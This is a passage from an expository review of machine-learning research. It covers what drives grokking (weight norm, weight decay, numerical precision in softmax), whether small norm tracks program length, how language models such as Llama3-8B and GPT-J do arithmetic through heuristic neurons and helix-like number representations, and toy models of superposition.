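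The evidence for a fixed weight-norm threshold is weaker than it seems, since each network was trained only once. Manir and Rupa stress that a network of ReLU neurons and one of GELU neurons (a smoother type) generalized at nearly the same norm, although the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long to generalize after memorizing. The GELU network had twice the weight decay, however, and with equal decay the ReLU network took only about 3.3 times as long. The transformer generalized at a norm of 0.0254 with a weight decay of 1 and at 0.0160 with a weight decay of 5, so the norm at which a network generalizes seems to depend on the decay.

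Some of the effect attributed to depth may also come from weight decay. Five networks with four layers of 256 neurons failed to memorize their training data at a decay of 0.002, but wider four-layer networks generalized in every run with a decay of 0.0005 and a higher learning rate. Only a narrow range of decay worked for the wider networks. They generalized fastest at 0.001. At 0.002 the penalty was too heavy for them even to memorize, and at 0.00001 they memorized but did not generalize within 400,000 steps.

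Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) controlled the norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first trained small feedforward networks normally on addition modulo 59, using 30 to 65 percent of all pairs. The average norm at which these networks reached 90 percent test accuracy, the critical value, was between 54.8 and 56.4 for every training set size, but it ranged from about 49 with strong weight decay to 63 with weak decay. They then trained copies of the same networks and, from a point after memorization, rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of the critical value.

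| Held norm (critical norm = 1) | Median steps until the network generalized |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at every norm in the table, so none of these values is a threshold. At the highest norm, a few of the 16 runs had not finished by step 30,000, so the true median may be slightly higher. The delay grew exponentially up to about 1.25 times the critical norm, roughly doubling with every extra 10 percent. Anyone who stopped at 20,000 steps would have concluded that a high norm prevents generalization. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect because the norm soon drifted back.

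A high norm slows generalization in these networks by more than slower changes in the weights' direction would explain. Each step does alter larger weights by a smaller fraction, but the held norms differ by a factor of only 1.5 and the delays by a factor of 19, whereas changing the learning rate eightfold changed the delay by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.2. For norms below the critical value, Truong and colleagues could not distinguish the norm's effect from that of stronger weight decay.

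Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same factor, and the rescaling in this experiment undoes this. The networks therefore could not reduce their total norm, yet they still switched to a general rule. This is evidence against the idea that a network has to reduce its norm before it can generalize. The result is compatible with circuit efficiency, because when the total norm is fixed, the circuit that gets larger logits from the same norm still has the lower loss.

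The effect has limits. Many transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, so the weights before such a layer can grow with little effect on the output. In one such transformer, Truong and colleagues found no single norm that controlled when the network generalized. When they removed the normalization, the exponential delay returned and was about twice as steep as in the feedforward networks. On another task, deciding whether an odd number of certain bits are on, the norm at which networks generalized varied with the amount of training data.

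### Generalizing while the norm rises

Networks can generalize without weight decay. Singh and colleagues trained networks without it to match an already grokked network, and these networks generalized while their weight norm kept rising. Singh and colleagues conclude that a falling norm does not explain grokking. But networks trained on 30 percent of the pairs, with neither weight decay nor a grokked network to match, did not generalize within 15,000 steps.

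Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, give a cleaner counterexample and explain why weight decay usually seems necessary. After memorizing, a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits. If the right answer has a logit of 2 and the only wrong answer has a logit of 0, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits lowers it to 0.018. They found that after memorization, the gradient points largely in the direction of this scaling, so training does little to find a better circuit.

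Without weight decay, the logits grow until the computer's arithmetic fails. In the standard calculation, the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), where the margin *m* is the right logit's lead over all the others combined. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^(−17) rounds to 1, so at a margin of 17 the calculated probability is exactly 1, and the gradient that should raise the right answer's logit is exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse, after the function that turns logits into probabilities.

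The researchers tested the explanation on networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained without weight decay on 40 percent of all sums modulo 113. With the standard calculation, test accuracy stayed at chance. When they replaced the exponential function with one that grows linearly for positive logits, the networks generalized and their norm rose substantially. With somewhat larger training sets, using 64-bit numbers let test accuracy rise further before it stalled. Manually setting the right answer's gradient to zero stopped generalization in much the same way as the arithmetic failure. With an optimizer that removes the part of the gradient that only scales the logits, the networks generalized without the usual long delay.

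On this account, weight decay helps because it keeps the logits within the range the computer can handle, so the scarce resource would be numerical precision. But Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) show in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that better code removes this shortage. They rewrote the standard gradient for the right answer, 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)) − 1, as −e^(−*m*)/(1 + e^(−*m*)), which is mathematically the same but avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

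This is a better test than replacing the exponential because it leaves the loss unchanged. On the task *a*² + *b*² modulo 97, without weight decay, test accuracy under the standard code rose to 61 percent, then dropped to 23 percent when the margin reached the limit. With the corrected code, it continued to 85 percent. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, networks generalized faster with the corrected code in all five runs. Part of the apparent need for small weights therefore came from a programming flaw. But 85 percent is still well short of perfect, so weight decay may have other benefits.

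Numerical failure is a poor explanation of the ungrokking experiments. According to Barron and colleagues, Varma and colleagues used 64-bit numbers, which raise the margin at which this failure begins from about 17 to about 37. Such a failure could stall or disrupt learning, but there is no obvious reason it would replace a working circuit with another at a predictable dataset size.

### Can the norm explanation be repaired?

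Those who think training saves weight norm can point to implicit regularization, which is gradient descent's tendency to find certain solutions even without an explicit penalty. In 2020, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li studied networks whose logits grow as a fixed power of the overall size of their weights. They proved that once such a network fits its training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy increases the margin relative to the norm, even though both grow without limit.

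In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by 4. If the margin rises from 10 to 60 while the norm doubles, scaling accounts for a factor of 4, and the remaining factor of 1.5 is a gain in efficiency. A rising norm is therefore compatible with training selecting efficient circuits. To detect such a gain, one would have to measure the margin divided by the square of the norm (or by a higher power with more layers).

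For the hardest cases, the repair remains a conjecture. Proofs of this kind usually assume that the loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, but with the replacement function that Prieto and colleagues used, the loss falls only as roughly the inverse square of the logits. The optimizer also matters, because Adam tends to favour solutions that are small by a different measure, the size of the largest weight. If the margin did not grow relative to the norm while such networks generalize, appealing to implicit regularization would no longer help.

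Networks can generalize while their norm rises, and they don't have to reach any particular norm first. A high norm does delay generalization in networks without normalization, and the ungrokking experiments directly support the claim that weight decay favours the circuit with the lower norm. Neither finding shows that a low norm is valuable in itself.

### Does a small norm mean a short program?

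Norm would be worth saving if it measured the length of the program that a network runs. Those who regard deep learning as a search for short programs need such a link, and Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers a proof of one. The title is stronger than the theorem. Let *K* be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, *θ* the list of a network's weights and *δ* the smallest size that a non-zero weight can have. For the squared norm, the theorem is

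min ‖*θ*‖² / *δ*² ~ *K* / log₂ *K*,

where the minimum covers all networks that compute the function, and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *K* grows without limit. The minimum norm thus corresponds to program length divided by its logarithm.

The theorem applies to transformers that run the same block of layers as many times as they need, with a context that grows by one position each time. Every weight is an integer multiple of *δ* and cannot exceed a fixed maximum. The activations have no such restriction, and the network may be as large as necessary. Given enough steps, these networks can run any computer program.

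The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has *N* non-zero weights. After removing the neurons that do nothing, we can describe the network by listing the locations and values of these weights. Each location takes about log₂ *N* bits and the values take comparatively little, so the whole list has about *N* log₂ *N* bits. Together with fixed code that simulates such networks, the list is a program for the same function, so it cannot be much shorter than *K*. *N* must therefore be at least about *K*/log₂ *K*. Each non-zero weight adds at least *δ*² to the squared norm, which gives the lower limit.

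The second half turns the shortest program for the function into a network. The positions of non-zero weights in a large, mostly empty grid store the program's bits. For instance, there are 41,664 ways to place three weights in an 8 × 8 grid, so three weights can store about 15 bits. A small circuit reads the grid one cell at a time, and another part of the network acts as a general-purpose computer and runs the program. As programs get longer, the weight norm of these extra parts becomes negligible compared with that of the grid.

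This is an impressive link between two very different quantities, but it doesn't cover ordinary trained networks. Most of these networks run through a fixed number of layers and stop, although language models that write out intermediate steps are closer to the looped design. Ordinary networks can also have very small useful weights, which breaks the connection between norm and description length. If four neurons carry the same signal, a weight of 1 on one of them has the same effect as a weight of 1/4 on each. Spreading the weight this way reduces the squared norm from 1 to 1/4 without making the function simpler. In Musat's setting, *δ* limits how far the norm can be reduced this way.

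The approximation is also poor at realistic sizes. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of size *δ*, but the grid constructed in the proof needs about 375,000, and the network takes more than six million steps to read it. For a function as simple as modular addition, the built-in computer would account for nearly all of the weight norm.

The theorem also concerns the best possible network, and Musat does not claim that training finds it. The theorem does not justify the simplicity prior that Wurgaft and colleagues assumed, either. Musat examined very wide looped networks with independently drawn random weights, and almost all of them either had a large norm or never produced any output. For networks without loops, Musat cites other work, including a result by Jacot that relates the smallest norm of a network that computes a function to the size of the smallest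 logic circuit that computes it. Circuit size may be the more relevant measure for such networks.

The ungrokking experiments suggest that weight norm does not always track program length in small transformers, because some networks replaced a short rule with a list of several hundred answers. If norm did track program length in ordinary networks, weight decay would penalize storage, one of the two kinds of resource that Binz and colleagues distinguish. Circuit efficiency and the preference for simple functions would then be two descriptions of the same pressure. We would also expect trained networks to use less storage and more running time, as the network in the proof does.

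If norm is not a proxy for program length, the winning circuit is efficient only as measured by the penalty, and a different penalty might favour another circuit. In the example with three weights, a penalty on the sum of their absolute values would be 3 for both (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so it would not push training away from the solution that triples the first input. Truong and colleagues cite experiments by Notsawo and colleagues in which penalties that favour other properties, such as having few non-zero weights, also led to grokking, often while the ordinary norm grew. A small norm would count as a saving of resources only if it also reduced the network's use of something else, such as neurons that another circuit could use.

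## Are the arithmetic heuristics of language models a cheap solution?

A language model does many things with the same neurons, so a circuit that needs few of them could leave more for other circuits. The partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 are a good test case because we know roughly which neurons carry them out. The models use surprisingly few of these neurons for the number of sums they can do. They also make mistakes that a proper addition algorithm would not.

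Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (six billion parameters), four models trained on general text with no extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt was a whole number from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators, a second number and an equals sign. The models read and write every number up to at least 500 as a single token (one unit of text), so they produce the whole answer in one step.

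### From the prompt to the answer

To find the components that matter, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on "226 − 68 =" and on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. Then they repeated the first run with one component's output replaced by its output from the second. They measured the effect on both answers:

effect = ½ × [(*P*\*(38) − *P*(38)) / *P*(38) + (*P*(158) − *P*\*(158)) / *P*\*(158)]

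Here *P* is the probability of an answer before the replacement and *P*\* is the probability after it. If the probability of 158 fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and the probability of 38 rose from 0.01 to 0.03, the two terms would be 0.5 and 2, and the effect would be 1.25. A component that plays no part in arithmetic has an effect close to zero.

In Llama3-8B, neurons in the first layer add information about each number separately. For example, one fires for numbers above 100 and another for numbers that end in 8. Three attention heads then copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position, where neurons in 16 later layers compute the answer. A simple classifier could extract the answer from the model's vectors with high accuracy only at this position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

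The circuit's score of 0.96 is based on the right answer's logit as a share of the highest logit, so it does not mean that the circuit gets 96 percent of the answers right. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the share is 0.95 but the circuit's answer is wrong.

Patching neurons one at a time showed that few of them matter. The researchers kept the 200 with the largest effects in each of the 16 layers, or 3,200 for each operator, and compared their activations with a list of simple rules. If a rule applied to 500 prompts, they took the 500 prompts that activated a neuron most and counted the neuron as matching the rule if the rule applied to about 60 percent or more of them. By this criterion, 91 percent of the neurons matched at least one rule.

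Some rules concern a range of numbers, and others concern a remainder or a pattern of digits. One neuron for addition favours results from 240 to 270, and one for subtraction favours multiples of 8. Another fires when both numbers are the same and raises the logit of 0. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often don't favour particular answers but seem to pass information to later layers.

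The researchers compiled the list of rules by inspecting neurons, and it includes so many ranges and remainders that some neurons may match a rule only loosely. Ablation is a better test of whether the model relies on the rules.

### How partial rules single out one answer

The neuron for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates for 226 − 68. Suppose, for illustration, that a second neuron promotes results that end in 8 and a third promotes those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The second neuron narrows the candidates to 158, 168 and 178. Divided by 3, these leave remainders of 2, 0 and 1, so only 158 fits all three neurons.

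Real neurons don't strike out candidates, however. They raise logits, and the logits add up. If each of the three rules raises the logits of the answers that fit it by the same amount *v*, the totals are:

| Possible answer | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder of 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | *v* | *v* | *v* | 3*v* |
| 168 | *v* | *v* | 0 | 2*v* |
| 178 | *v* | *v* | 0 | 2*v* |
| 152 | *v* | 0 | *v* | 2*v* |
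| 188 | 0 | *v* | *v* | 2*v* |

The right answer, 158, ranks first for any positive *v*, but its lead may be small. Of the numbers from 0 to 999, 44 get a total of 2*v*. If *v* is 1, the model gives 158 a probability of about 1 percent. The probability rises to 76 percent if *v* is 5 and to over 99 percent if *v* is 10. One stray neuron that adds another *v* to 168 would produce a tie. A network that works this way therefore needs strong rules or many overlapping ones.

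### Switching the rules off

In the first ablation test, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one rule. They tested Llama3-8B on 100 prompts where the rule applied and 100 where it did not, all of which the model normally completed correctly. On average, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from 95 percent on the first group and by less on the second. We would expect a partial drop if several rules support each answer. Some neurons also fail to fire on prompts that fit their rule.

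In the second test, the researchers worked out which rules applied to a prompt and switched off neurons that followed those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. The two numbers and the operator are therefore enough to predict fairly well which neurons affect the model's accuracy on a prompt, which is good evidence that the rules are more than labels the researchers attached afterwards.

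The researchers also compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rule neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, so missing rules did not explain the errors, but those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit. The samples and the difference are small, but the result is consistent with the model making errors when the right answer's logit isn't raised far enough above the others.

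To see how the rules develop, the researchers examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 training steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The neurons took on their final rules gradually, with no sign of a sudden change like the one in grokking. At each stage, the neurons that already followed their final rule provided on average 79 percent of the rule neurons' total contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the researchers saw no sign that the model had first used a different method.

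That history, though, comes from a model that was poor at arithmetic. By the end of training, Pythia-6.9B got only 30 percent of the additions and 4 percent of the subtractions right. It got 75 percent of the divisions right, but half of the division prompts have the answer 0. How it acquired its rules may therefore be weak evidence of how a model that is good at arithmetic does. Step 23,000 was also the first checkpoint at which the model did arithmetic reasonably well, so an earlier mechanism could have formed and disappeared before then.

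### Waves, clocks and separate paths

Other researchers' descriptions of addition in language models sound much tidier. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained the 48-layer model GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.74 percent of new sums right. They treated the logits of all possible answers as a curve and broke it down into waves. A wave with a period of 10 raises the logits of every tenth number, so it can pick out the last digit, and a wave with a period of 2 separates odd from even. Waves with long periods raise the logits of all numbers of roughly the right size.

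Removing the slow waves from the output of the neuron layers reduced accuracy to 36 percent. The model still got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers reduced accuracy to 78 percent and caused errors of less than 6. The slow waves therefore help estimate the size of the answer, while the fast waves help determine its exact value.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They found a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles on which the numbers come round again after 2, 5, 10 and 100. In their formula, a fixed table of weights multiplies the nine values

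*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on one sum, replaced the vector for the first number with the fitted helix for a different number, and measured how much the logit for the answer to the new sum rose. It rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real vector for that number. A polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect.

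They propose that the models add by turning these circles, as in the trigonometric circuit for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. For 15 + 93, the angles on the circle of period 10 are 180 and 108 degrees. They add up to 288 degrees, the position of 8, which is the last digit of the sum, 108.

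Using several circles makes some errors likelier than others. If all four count equally, each possible answer gets the following total:

| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 109 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 113 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

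The circles can't separate 108 from 8, so the model needs the straight line to do that. Among answers of about the right size, 98 and 118 are the easiest to confuse with 108, and real models do tend to be off by multiples of 10. Zhou and colleagues found that 93 percent of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their test.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a third description. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced addition in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. For 47 + 38, a rough estimate of 80 to 89 and a last digit of 5 would give 85, because exactly one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5.

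### One mechanism or several?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the model at different levels. If a vector contains the answer's position on the circle of period 10, a neuron whose weights point towards 8 will fire for answers that end in 8. Someone who examined only that neuron would record a rule about the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such waves describe the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons well. The model kept about three-quarters of its performance when they replaced those inputs with the fitted waves. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also correspond closely to the slow and fast waves in GPT-2-XL.

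Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves are part of the mechanism but think they explain only part of it, because the rules also use other features and cover multiplication and division. Some evidence supports this, as the helix was less effective than the nine main directions of variation in GPT-J's own vectors for dividing by 5 and rounding down, and for multiplying by 1.5.

The accounts also make some claims that can't all be true of the same model. If a model builds a helix for the sum before it reads off the answer, its later neurons respond to something close to a finished result, which wouldn't exist if each rule worked directly from the two numbers. The evidence for an intermediate helix is good in GPT-J but weaker in Llama3.1-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines. They allow that a model may use the clock together with other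 methods.

Findings also differ on the role of attention. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the attention layers help work out the last digit. In Llama3-8B, the three main heads only copy the numbers and the operator. The models differ in size, design and training, so both findings could be correct.

A shorter description of a network's arithmetic is convenient for researchers but doesn't reduce the resources the network uses. A helix takes nine values to write down and a list of rules takes many pages, but both can describe the same neurons with the same weights.

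### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A model needs fewer neurons if it uses the same ones for arithmetic in different kinds of text. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested for such sharing by giving three Llama models, with one, three and eight billion parameters, the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. When they replaced these neurons' activations with averages, the circuit's score fell rapidly in every format, while doing the same to as many random neurons had little effect.

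This is close to the test that Kumar and colleagues would need to check their suspicion that a language model adds pencils with one mechanism and ducks with another. The models seem to do the last stage of arithmetic in the same place, whatever form the problem takes. The rules vary more between formats than the neurons do. In the eight-billion-parameter model, an average of only 31 percent of the shared neurons across the four operators had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, though the types usually overlapped.

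Naganna and colleagues also studied problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of different circuits.

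The conclusion is reasonable, but the high repair rates are weaker evidence for it than they appear. These neurons write the answer into the output, so copying their activations from a correct run more or less copies the answer. The experiment shows that the formats share an output stage, but the failure may begin earlier, in circuits that differ between formats.

Llama-3-8B got 97 percent of a set of multiplications right when they were written as Python code, 75 percent in symbols and 65 percent in words. The neurons that produce the answers can evidently do better than they do on symbols, so a shortage of these neurons cannot explain all of the model's errors.

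*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared arithmetic with grammar and word meaning in five models. The circuits for sums written in numerals and in number words were similar, and both differed from the circuits for language tasks. If arithmetic has neurons largely to itself, it takes up capacity that the model could have used for other tasks. The study does not establish this, because it traced connections between attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. Two tasks can use different neurons in the same block, or reach the same neurons through different connections.

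Kisako and colleagues also asked the models which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 × 5 to calculate first. The circuit for this task did not transfer well to calculating the result. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on something like a bag of heuristics instead of working through an expression step by step, but they did not test this.

### What the rules could save

The simplest argument that the heuristics use few resources is that there are far more addition problems than neurons used to solve them. Llama3-8B uses about 3,200 neurons in its middle and late layers to add, and there are 501,501 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 upwards whose sum is at most 1,000. The tests used only numbers from 0 to 300, which can form 90,601 pairs, but that is still about 28 pairs for each neuron.

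This comparison is misleading because each neuron has many parameters. In Llama3-8B, a neuron has three lists of 4,096 weights, so 3,200 neurons contain about 39 million parameters. A complete table of the 501,501 sums would take about 5 million bits. Song and Ye measured a storage rate of 0.785 bits per parameter in their small transformers. At that rate, the neurons could store about 31 million bits, or six such tables. The neurons probably do other work as well, and the rate may not apply to a large model, but the number of neurons still does not show that the rules take less space than a table would.

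A better argument for the heuristics is that they make good use of limited examples, even if they save no parameters. A lookup table has entries only for sums the model has seen in training, and many pairs of three-digit numbers may be rare or missing in ordinary text. A neuron that promotes results from 150 to 180 can help with a pair that never appeared in training.

Better accuracy may also justify the extra computation that circles require. A model could add two numbers by adding their positions on the straight line, without multiplying sines and cosines. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles because the line is too imprecise, and they report preliminary evidence that GPT-J would be considerably less accurate with the line alone. This is plausible because circles can space numbers farther apart. On a line of length 2, a hundred evenly spaced numbers are 0.02 apart. On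 a circle of radius 1 with a period of 10, neighbours are 0.62 apart, so the same amount of noise is far less likely to make the model confuse them.

Those who consider the heuristics efficient also point to depth. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to produce the answer, while addition as taught in school proceeds column by column. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied tasks in which a machine with a limited number of states reads symbols one after another. They proved that a transformer can do such a task with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, and found that training can discover such shortcuts.

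Carrying in addition shows how that is possible. A column whose digits add up to 8 or less never passes on a carry, one whose digits add up to 10 or more always does, and one whose digits add up to 9 passes on whatever it receives. Two neighbouring columns together also behave in one of these three ways. A network can therefore combine columns in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and work out the carries across 64 columns in 6 rounds.

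Depth probably doesn't rule out the school method for the sums in these experiments. Numbers up to 300 have at most three columns to add, and Llama3-8B has about 16 layers left once both numbers have reached the last position. A shortage of layers would better explain why a model doesn't use the method for long numbers, or for long chains of calculations that it has to finish in a single pass.

A more important limit may be what a layer of neurons can compute. In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors reported in *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* that a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello also relies on many narrow rules. A programmer would write one rule for capturing pieces and loop over every square, but a layer of neurons can't loop. Each neuron's weights tie it to particular squares, so the network may need a separate copy of the rule for each part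 of the board. Rules that look needlessly specific may therefore be the only kind a single layer can use.

Simple sums probably make up a small share of language models' training text. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to such a sum and the average loss on these tokens is 0.1. Perfect arithmetic would then lower the model's overall loss by only 0.000001. On Lieder and Griffiths's account, a strategy that is right 97 percent of the time is better than an exact one if getting the last 3 percent right would take neurons that are more useful elsewhere.

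However, the same fact supports the opposite view, because training exerts little pressure to improve a clumsy circuit that hardly raises the loss. Separating the two explanations would require finding out whether the neurons a better circuit would need are more useful for something else.

### Signs of an accident

The models' errors are the most obvious evidence that their heuristics are not an efficient solution. Llama3-8B got 97 percent of additions, 96 percent of subtractions and 84 percent of multiplications right. Llama3-70B, with almost nine times as many parameters, was better at multiplication but not at addition. If the errors came from having too few parameters, the larger model should have added more accurately. Nikankin and colleagues think that real improvement may require fundamental changes to how models are built and trained.

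The fine-tuned GPT-2-XL makes that less certain. It is smaller than any of the four models, but after extra training on addition it was almost perfectly accurate on numbers up to 260, and it still combined rough estimates with exact last digits. The method can therefore be highly accurate, at least on a limited range of numbers. General models may make errors because they have had little practice at arithmetic, or because improving at it would lower their training loss very little.

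Accuracy also depends on the prompt. GPT-J got 23 percent of additions right in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, but 80.5 percent when Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added instructions. The range of numbers must explain some of that difference, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the instructions alone improved accuracy significantly.

The persistence of early rules is harder to interpret. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that a model may settle on simple strategies too early in training and then reinforce them. But useful rules should also persist and grow stronger in a network that uses its resources well. To test between these explanations, an experimenter could switch off the rule neurons at an early checkpoint, retrain them from random weights and compare the final model with one trained without interruption. If the retrained model were more accurate with the same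 number of neurons, the early rules would have been limiting the original model's accuracy.

Separate neurons for each operator would be a sign of waste, since addition and subtraction have much in common. Nikankin and colleagues estimate that roughly 45 percent of the important neurons are unique to an operator. They base this on an average overlap of 54 percent between the neurons of any two operators, calculated as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in both sets. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with that overlap would share about 2,240, or 70 percent of each set, so the operators are less separate than the 45 percent figure suggests.

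Some separation may also be unavoidable. If a neuron handles addition as a forward rotation around a circle and subtraction as a backward one, the sine of the second number must have opposite signs in the two calculations. The neuron's weights are fixed, so this is possible only if information about the operator changes its input. Neurons that respond to a range of results could work for both operators more easily, provided that the model has already computed an approximate result.

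### The missing comparison

Nobody has shown whether Llama3-8B, with its architecture unchanged, could add just as accurately with a circuit that uses fewer resources. Without such a circuit to compare against, we can say that the rules use a small part of the model, but not that they use no more than necessary.

A language model might be able to add with a few hundred neurons. The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues used 512 neurons to add on five circles, and the language model's helix has four circles and a line. But the small network did nothing else, so its neurons had no other computations to disturb, and it never had to decide whether a sum was above or below 100.

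Zhou and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment on GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters. The model reached only 54 percent test accuracy when they trained it on addition from random weights. They then gave it the token vectors, including those for numbers, from a model already trained on text. They kept these vectors fixed and trained everything else from random weights. Accuracy rose to 100 percent, and the result was consistent across five seeds.

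The second network has the same architecture as the first, so a much better setting of the parameters was available, but training from random weights did not find it. This is clear evidence that search can fall short even when addition is the only task. The researchers compared only accuracy, so the result does not show that the better network used fewer resources. They also measured that accuracy on new sums. The first network may have memorized its training examples, in which case it could have been close to optimal for its training loss.

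The experiment also suggests that ordinary text teaches a model a good representation of numbers. Dates, prices and page numbers may all contribute to this representation, so attributing all the space it takes up to the addition circuit would overstate the resources that circuit uses.

Researchers could run the missing test on Llama3-8B by removing the 3,200 neurons, putting fewer in their place, and training only the replacements to restore both arithmetic and the model's predictions on ordinary text. Ordinary text is included because the original neurons may have other uses. If 300 replacements did as well as the original 3,200, the original circuit would be using more neurons than it needs. If accuracy fell steadily as the number of replacements shrank, the case that the circuit uses neurons efficiently would be stronger, though training might again have missed a better solution.

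Any alternative to the heuristics has to work with numbers as the model receives them. Llama3-8B receives 226 as one token, so it can't add column by column until it has recovered the separate digits. Rules about ranges and remainders may suit that kind of input. Gemma-2-9B receives each digit as a separate token, which makes column addition a more natural alternative. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a similar analysis might lead to different conclusions for such models.

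## Do features share neurons because width is scarce?

How many neurons a language model should use for arithmetic depends on what else those neurons could do. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is that a network has more useful features than neurons, so some features have to share, and sharing makes good use of limited width. Another is that features end up on the same neuron by chance early in training and stay there. Small networks trained on artificial data help distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers who generate the data know exactly which features it contains.

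### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Let *x* be the list of feature values and *W* a table of weights that gives each feature a direction in the narrow layer. The network computes

*h* = *Wx* and *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

*W*ᵀ is the table *W* with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction in which it wrote it. The list *b* holds adjustable constants called biases. The loss is the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, weighted by how important each feature is. The features are sparse, meaning each is zero most of the time.

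The smallest case has two features, one dimension and no biases. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, independently of the other. A network that drops one feature and stores the other perfectly has an expected squared error of *p*, because it is off by 1 whenever the dropped feature is on. The alternative is to give the features weights of 1 and −1, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. The outputs are then ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*):

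| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h* | Outputs | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | (1 − *p*)² |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 | *p*² |

The shared dimension fails only when both features are on, so its expected error is 2*p*². This is less than *p*, the error from dropping a feature, whenever *p* is below 0.5. At *p* = 0.05, sharing gives an error of 0.005 and dropping a feature gives 0.05. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that the ReLU is essential. Without it, the best linear readout of *h* explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

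This result depends on which alternatives are considered. In a comment published with the original paper, Tom McGrath described another code for this case, in which both features have the same weight, 1/√2. Each output is then half the sum of the two features, which is wrong only when exactly one of them is on. The expected error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is lower than that of the code with opposite signs when *p* is above one third. If the network can also use biases, it can output the average value of a dropped feature, but the code with opposite signs improves too, and again has the lowest error of the three codes for any *p* below 0.5.

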